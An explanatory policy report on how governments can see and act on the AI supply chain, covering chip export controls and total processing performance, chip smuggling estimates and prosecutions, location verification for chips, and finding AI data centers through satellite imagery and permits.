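# Which parts of the AI supply chain a state can see and act on

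## What seeing and acting mean in the AI supply chain

The artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain is the sequence of companies and goods, from chips to finished products, that an AI system depends on. Firms in the chain design or manufacture chips, run the data centers that house them, rent out processing power, train models, distribute models or build products on them. Governments try to influence this chain for reasons including national security, crime and consumer protection. They mostly have to work through the companies, since officials do not run the chips or models themselves. How much a government can do therefore depends on which companies it can reach and what those companies know.

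No full map of the AI supply chain exists, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a large partial one. The researchers started from 36 model providers and searched the web month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents, which produced a map linking about 9,700 organizations. They call an organization upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. The map is densest around the model developers, because the search began there, and it leaves out private deals. An official who has not yet used any legal power would see roughly the same picture.

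### One model's path

Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because a small controversy in March 2026 made the later part of its path through the supply chain public.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the early part of the supply chain, which is common to all large models. Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and data center operators install them by the thousand. A developer needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It can buy its own chips, but more commonly it rents them from a cloud provider.

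The developer then trains the model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and one large training run can take 10^25 of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model to get answers, which is called inference. Fine-tuning is training an existing model further to change how it behaves.

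At this point the developer decides whether to release the model's weights, which matters a great deal to a state. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them, usually from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Moonshot's models are open-weight. The company released the larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos, two closed models from the American company Anthropic (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). A government can withdraw a closed model by dealing with one company, but that does not work once other people have copied the weights.

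Many people used Kimi K2.5 under another name. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2, and reports soon followed that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor had trained Kimi K2.5 further and used it through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts training and inference for others, under a commercial partnership. Cursor's launch materials had presented Composer 2 as a new model without naming Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A co-founder of Cursor later called the omission "a miss".

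So a programmer who typed a request into Cursor was using Cursor's product, Fireworks' servers and Moonshot's weights. The chain can be longer. When Microsoft (2026) added the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro to its cloud in November, Fireworks supplied the inference infrastructure and Microsoft handled deployment and governance for business customers. Companies that stand between the developer and the user in this way, and can observe or block use, are intermediaries. Anyone may avoid them by downloading the weights, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who use a model that large will therefore use somebody else's machines.

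### Legibility

An official outside the AI supply chain needs it to be legible. Legibility is how far an activity leaves records or traces that a state can read and interpret. The political scientist James C. Scott made the idea prominent in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments simplify what they govern in order to control it. His later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher needs a single name, and the state provides the name Route 77.

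Much of the AI supply chain also looks different to insiders and officials. Engineers know what a training run is for, while an official has to rely on a chip count, a name on a cloud invoice or a FLOP total. These traces are unevenly spread, as they were in Scott's history. When Florence took a census in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, but only a fifth did in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, where officials seldom went.

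Scott warned that measurement changes what is measured and narrows the measurer's attention. France taxed houses by their doors and windows until 1917, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible. Foresters in Prussia and Saxony counted only saleable timber, then replanted whole forests in single-species rows that were easier to count, and the second generation of trees did badly. An AI rule that counted only training FLOP would run both risks, since developers would have a reason to shift effort into fine-tuning or inference, which the rule would not count. In a fair reply to Scott in Cato Unbound, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people from local disorder in places it cannot see.

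### Watching from the center and cutting off

Seeing an activity and stopping it are separate powers. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states acquire each of them over international networks, which tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone passes through. A state with authority over a hub may be able to read what flows through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. It may also be able to shut others out of the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. In the AI supply chain, a chokepoint is a stage with so few operators that an order to them stops most of the activity.

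To see or act through a hub on its territory, a state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub, and these can support one power without the other. Farrell and Newman's example is the American internet industry. Under the surveillance program PRISM, the US government could compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners, but it had few means of making the same companies cut foreigners off, because it had largely committed itself to keeping online commerce free of government control.

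A state can also act without seeing. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever physically holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. The holder doesn't need to know what the chip was computing. A state can likewise end an activity it doesn't understand by ordering a data center to drop a customer.

Scholars disagree about whether hubs confer lasting power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman set out to answer, argued that networks have several possible hubs and that the imbalances shrink with time. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared infrastructure. The AI supply chain includes both goods that depend on hubs and goods that don't. Advanced chips pass through a handful of firms, while anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can pass a copy to anyone else.

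### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for acting at the hardware end, arguing that compute has four properties that suit it to regulation.

- **Detectability.** A cluster for training large models contains tens of thousands of chips, draws up to dozens of megawatts and sits in a building that can cost billions of dollars and needs permits. The authors cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide in 2023 had a capacity above 100 megawatts.
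- **Excludability.** The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center AI chips. TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes in 2020. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC relies on.

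Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties because they are information. A company can keep a dataset or a training method secret, but after publication anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and removing the original does nothing to the copies. One person's use does not get in the way of another's. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is awkward for different reasons: skill is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control people. The authors rated each input, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

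| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, not calculations, but the contrast between compute and everything else is wide enough to hold even if some ratings are disputed. It also helps explain why the United States aims its export controls at chips and chipmaking equipment. The one high rating for trained models fits the small number of organizations that build frontier models, which the paper puts in the tens, but it would be wrong for published weights, which any number of people can hold.

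The authors acknowledge limits to this argument. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Even if a state found it, learning which models run there would require the owner to monitor customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy problems. Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by their 2024 estimate, so small deployments are hard to find. Some specialized models with dangerous abilities need little compute at any stage. A state can use compute to see and act on large training runs and large inference services, but this works poorly for a small group with a copy of the weights.

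### The accountability horizon

Further down the chain, officials can learn little from hardware, and the companies they could ask instead often do not know the answers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of a firm's view its accountability horizon. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about the chain beyond that.

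Cursor's customers, for example, dealt with Cursor, and its launch materials did not mention Moonshot. Moonshot knew about Cursor through a partnership, but it would not know about someone who downloaded the weights and ran them privately.

System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's request, can also be hidden. Several companies in a chain can each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each company can see only its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the lack of information-sharing between firms to commercial confidentiality, and adds that some risks come from how components interact and appear only in use.

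Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing the risk of an AI system requires knowing how its maker built it and how its customers use it, and that in many cases no single firm knows both. They think this makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible", which is a serious objection to laws that rely on it, such as the EU's AI Act. They base their argument on how companies sell AI services and do not measure how many firms can trace their chains. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a company to verify who its customers are and keep records of them, would help, but by their account only for a step or two along the chain. Legal rights to information have a similar limit. EU law entitles people to learn who has received their personal data, but a company that does not know the recipients can name only categories of them.

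A state is better placed than any one firm to see the supply chain, because it can demand records from each company and combine them. But it has to trace the chain one company at a time, and the next company may be in another country.

### Five questions for each stage

An official can ask the same five questions at every stage of the chain. The answers to the first three determine what the state can see, and the answers to the last two determine what it can stop.

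1. Who holds a record of the activity? A cloud provider has invoices. A person who runs downloaded weights at home may leave no record with anyone.
2. Can the state compel the holder to hand the record over?
3. How much of the activity does the record cover? A complete record from one company may still miss most of what goes on elsewhere.
4. Whom can the state order to stop the activity?
5. Does the stop hold, or do people move to another supplier, another country or another copy?

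Farrell and Newman's account of SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, clearly shows how a state can see and act through a network. By 2016 SWIFT carried messages for some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. It had refused an anti-money-laundering body's request for its records in 1992, but it gave in to US Treasury subpoenas after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when a duplicate data center in Virginia made resistance especially hard. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. In 2018 the United States threatened new restrictions against the EU's wishes, SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions again, and Germany's foreign minister began to talk of European payment channels beyond American reach.

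## Tracking advanced chips after they are sold

A state can best answer the five questions at the start of the supply chain, where few companies make advanced chips and each knows how many it shipped. The answers get worse after the first sale. Once a chip has gone through a server builder and one or two distributors, an official may find nobody who can say where it is.

### Counting chips at the factory

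TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Nearly every major AI chip also uses TSMC's packaging process, which joins the processor to its memory. This high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, in an industry that had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. The most advanced chip factories also depend on ASML's lithography machines.

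Chip design is less concentrated than manufacturing. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues put its share at over 90%. That figure may now be too high, since analysts expected Google to produce about three million of its own AI chips in 2026. This matters little for counting chips, because TSMC makes Google's chips too.

The United States can apply its export controls to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it rewrote its regulations in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

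Licensing decisions can change which chips a factory makes. In March 2026, uncertainty over US rules stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, so Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

A factory can know how many chips it has made and still be wrong about who is buying them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* relays an allegation that China's Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The November rule addresses this kind of problem. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips fall under export controls, and BIS has now narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption when it has not approved the chip's designer.

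### Total processing performance

Export rules need a number that determines which chips they cover. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers.

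Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers most often use as a unit of computing power, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers because the chip processes them twice as fast. In October 2023, BIS set its main licensing threshold for data-center chips at a TPP of 4,800, so the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold.

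TPP also lets officials add different kinds of chips into one total. A January 2025 rule would have let each firm in a middle tier of countries import about 27 million TPP a year without a license, the equivalent of 1,700 H100s. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* objected that this capped imports by each firm but not by the country as a whole. BIS never enforced the rule and has now formally rescinded most of it. But the objection applies beyond that rule, because officials can use a total only if they know which chips to count.

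### After the first sale

Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that will not use them. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "We sell chips to computer companies who assemble chips from our company." Those companies build servers and sell them, sometimes to distributors who resell them. Nvidia has fewer records of its chips after they reach the server builder, and the server builder has fewer after they reach a distributor.

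A chip can change owners without any official knowing. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip. It also recommended that chip companies and their distributors check buyers more thoroughly and impose similar duties on any distributor they sell to.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already on the market. Smuggled chips are the hardest to track because they may have no formal records for financial investigators or supply chain analysts to follow. Barnett adds that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power, so most of it can be found even when individual chips cannot. The chips that cannot be found can still matter if there are enough of them for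 a large, unmonitored training run.

### What officials do at each step

The exporter first applies for a license from BIS, which can refuse it, approve it or approve it with conditions. BIS has the most control over the transaction at this stage because the chip has not left yet. The decision is also political. The United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that these sales help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to slow China's drive to make its own chips.

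The buyer signs an end-user statement declaring who they are, what the chips are for and where they will go. Officials can check the statement and prosecute if it is false, but until they check it they have only the buyer's word.

In an end-use check, US officials visit the buyer to test its assurances, either before the license is granted or after delivery. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes where the chips are from who has access to them and what they are computing. During a visit, officials can establish where the chips are that day. They can learn less about who has access and very little about use, because a rack of servers looks the same whatever it is running. US officials have no general right of entry abroad, so a check depends on the cooperation of the buyer and usually of the host government.

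In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" and its job of cracking down on smuggling as almost impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that inspections are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring, so more money would help only to a degree.

Customs and trade data cover many transactions and need no cooperation from the buyer. Ansari cites work that uses customs codes to find countries through which restricted goods pass. But the code for chips covers integrated circuits of every kind, so the data can point to a suspicious route but cannot identify a particular H100. US authorities have sometimes gathered better evidence by hiding tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip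 Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) attributes this to a Reuters report based on two people with direct knowledge.

Prosecution comes last. It can punish and deter, but the chips have usually gone by then.

### How many chips have gone missing

Nobody has a direct count of the AI chips smuggled into China. A 2025 CNAS report estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate is inferred from scattered public evidence.

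The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, according to Transformer's summary of the investigation. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* implies a price of about $25,000 for an H100. At that price, $1 billion would buy 40,000 chips, or 160,000 over a year at the same pace. The real number was probably lower, because newer chips cost more and smugglers may charge a premium. It is still roughly in line with the CNAS median, which mildly supports both estimates.

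Culper Research, a short-seller (a firm that profits if a company's share price falls), makes a much larger claim. It alleges that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026, with help from illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries (Quartz 2026). Culper has a financial interest in the allegation, and its revenue figure doesn't separate out smuggled chips.

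US prosecutions are better documented than the smuggling estimates but account for fewer chips. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had shut down a China-linked smuggling network. In March 2026 it charged three men tied to the server builder Super Micro, including a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren lists cases involving an alleged $160 million in H100 and H200 chips, $510 million in diverted servers, and millions of dollars in chips that went through Malaysia and Thailand. Even if the first two amounts, $670 million in total, had been spent entirely on chips at $25,000 each, they would have bought about 27,000 chips, less than a fifth of CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in a single year. Either the estimates are too high or most smuggling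 is never prosecuted. The second seems likelier because so few people are looking for smuggled chips.

Reporters did much to expose the trade in restricted chips. The New York Times found vendors openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market. Singaporean authorities also charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly connected to chips for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. There is no registry of chips that could have revealed the trade.

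Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being diverted. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". After the Super Micro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who license Nvidia's sales. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang changed his position, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China.

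Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, which is compatible with the smuggling because a seller can follow the rules and still lose track of a server after it is resold. Megaspeed, a Singapore chip buyer, is at the center of a federal export-control investigation. On December 1, Huang told House investigators in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. In his Senate statement two days later, he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the later wording.

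Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, demanded that Nvidia preserve every record relating to the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress can press an American company for its files in this way, but it has much less power over a buyer in Singapore, whose files would show where the chips went next.

### Asking a chip where it is

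Location verification would get some of that information from the chip itself. The most developed version works like this:

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, which the chip can use to sign messages. Nvidia's H100 already has one.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a query containing a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the query and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number shows that the answer is not an old recording.
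4. The server measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* cannot exceed *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it. Light covers about 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal makes a round trip. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, so the chip can't be there. Several servers in different places narrow the area further.

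Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and network equipment adds delays. Both effects can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. The method is much less precise than GPS, but GPS signals don't get through data center walls and are easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that country-level precision is enough for export controls.

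The IAPS paper puts the cost below $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, assumes 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The total would be up to $12.5 million annually, about the price of 500 H100s.

The method has more serious limits than its price. A regulator cannot locate a chip that is offline or doesn't reply, or tell whether someone has smuggled it or put it in storage. Ansari treats large-scale faking of replies as a theoretical concern for now. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the proposal doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. A chip can also pass every check in an approved Malaysian data center while its user is elsewhere.

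*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cautiously supports location checks. It expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. Its preferred design combines signed queries with physical inspections that follow up on leads. A single entity would know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a third party certified by BIS would run the servers. The record of each chip now breaks when it is sold, and fixing that may be as valuable as measuring distance.

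### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of enactment, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026). Options include signed location queries and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a site could prepare for them. In November the bill was one of three on chip security under consideration for the annual defense bill, whose final text negotiators expected to release in December.

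The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the mandates, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said of the requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. Nvidia already offers customers Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across data centers that could indicate which country they are in.

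Nvidia's public objection has been about trust. It says its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Supporters of location tracking, such as the CAIS Action Fund, reply that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, and that Nvidia already collects more invasive operational data. They are right about what the software does, but foreign buyers might still distrust a chip that reports to a server Washington approves, and some might turn to Huawei. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and scale, so losing buyers to Huawei was then more a future risk than an immediate one.

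### How ready the hardware is

Location queries are one of 20 mechanisms that Ansari rated in April 2026 on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems exist, "near-term" means that engineers could build it without fundamental research, "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is a concept only. These are the ratings most relevant to chips:

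| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Export controls on hardware | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Trade data analysis | Currently deployable |
| Registry of individual chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by reply time, in software | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant location checks built into the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
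| Off switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Limits on networking between chips | Speculative |
| Several governments jointly approving each training run | Speculative |

Officials can use the mechanisms available now to refuse a sale or look for a chip. Mechanisms that would disable a diverted chip are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to carry them. One design would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its license expired. Many governments would object to a foreign state having that power over their data centers, and the engineering does not resolve that objection.

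### The five-country license

Without such a switch, BIS has fallen back on requiring licenses in more places. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and transfers within those countries need one too. The Commerce Secretary determined that the five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The requirement lets BIS see a sale before it happens, and later transfers if the parties comply.

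The rule's license requirement excludes buyers headquartered in the United States and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. An American cloud company can therefore stock a data center in Malaysia without a license, and the exporter only has to report the transaction. The exclusion makes sense as a way of relying on US jurisdiction, since officials can demand records from the parent company. But the exporter's report doesn't show who is using the chips, which is why another part of the same rule deals with remote access.

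## Finding the data centers

Smuggled chips may have no paperwork, but running thousands of them together takes a building, a large supply of electricity and cooling equipment. An official who has lost track of the chips can look for the building instead, and can do much of that search without the owner's help.

### What a large site shows from outside

The most detailed public search comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of large AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features in a satellite image together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Diesel backup generators sit in rows beside it. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation usually looks like a gray slab covered in metal boxes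 and cables, while in China it is often indoors.

Satellite images can reveal a data center while it is still being built. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, with each pixel covering 10 meters on a side, but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were closed. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because the site matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

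Paper records fill in some of what the images leave out. A US developer typically needs building, water and air quality permits from local authorities. The air quality permit is often the most useful, because it gives the number and power of the diesel generators. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of new demand provide more information. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, also suggests watching water use and job advertisements. Companies that borrow against a particular site describe it to their lenders, and public bond filings can disclose some of these details.

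Company announcements need checking against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its builder, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also moved the site's completion date from 2025 to December 2026.

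### From 100,000 chips to cooling towers

Epoch's formulas relate the number of chips to the electricity they need and the cooling equipment that a satellite can see. The table applies them to a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and lighting.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Eight H100s per server, each server drawing up to 10.2 kW | 127.5 MW |
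| All computing equipment | 14% more for equipment outside the servers (Epoch's figure) | 145 MW of IT power |
| Whole site at peak | 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies, 1.4 times for others (Epoch's figures) | 174–203 MW |
| Cooling towers | 30 MW of heat per tower, as at a Google site in Omaha | 5 to 7 towers |
| Backup generators | 3 MW each, enough to run the whole site | About 60 to 70 |
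| Capital cost | $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (Epoch's figure) | $5.5 billion |

The number of towers is a range because the cooling plant must remove at least the heat from the computing equipment and at most the heat from the whole site. At Omaha, Epoch counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and modeled their total capacity as 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. The estimate for the chips also holds up against *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which puts 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking.

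An analyst usually has to work backward from the cooling towers to the chips, and the errors grow along the way. Epoch says its estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For this cluster, that range is 104 to 203 MW, or roughly 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was 77% to 118% of that figure, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on those cases.

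Uncertainty about the type of chip adds further error, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 MW of IT power and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch. At that ratio, the same 145 MW would supply about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts can seldom see which chips a building holds, so Epoch infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

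The largest mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can house tens of thousands of chips.

### How much Epoch has found

The database began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest US sites. Epoch estimated then that it covered 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database now holds 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

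The best public database, Epoch's, leaves out between 20% and 70% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the missing capacity may not be secret, because Epoch mostly looks for the biggest sites and acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand records should be able to find considerably more of it.

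### What operators have to disclose

Local permits are the richest source in the United States, but local governments decide what to publish, and some put nothing online. A permit also covers only what the applicant asked for. At its first Memphis site, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company removed the extra ones after public complaints. A satellite image from that October shows 12, and by then the authorities had permanently approved 15. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch researchers quoted by TechSpot.

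The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report each site's energy and water use every year to a European database. By the formula above, 500 kilowatts powers only about 340 H100s, so the rule covers far smaller sites than satellites can find. It exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection, and the public sees only totals. The first round of reports, due in September 2024, was far from complete. The reports cover how efficiently a site uses energy but not what it computes.

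US federal energy statistics have come mostly from utilities and from sample surveys that do not name buildings. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration tried a mandatory emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, who, like AI operators, fill buildings with chips that run day and night. The industry sued, and the agency dropped the survey within weeks and agreed to destroy the responses. The episode suggests that US officials would need clearer legal authority to make AI operators answer.

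### Sites too small to recognize

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site can be before each detection method fails. Satellites still work well for sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which the paper puts at 10 MW (Epoch's formula gives closer to 15 MW). Such a site fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling equipment, and only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

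A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW limit comes from a test of one open-source image classifier, which recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The researchers say intelligence agencies may do better.

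Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike an office, a data center draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Investigators would also need the utility to hand over its records, which a foreign government is unlikely to allow.

Barnett warns that distributed training, which splits a training run among clusters in different places, could let a developer train a dangerous model on clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Internet providers could look for the traffic between these clusters, but a competent adversary might disguise it.

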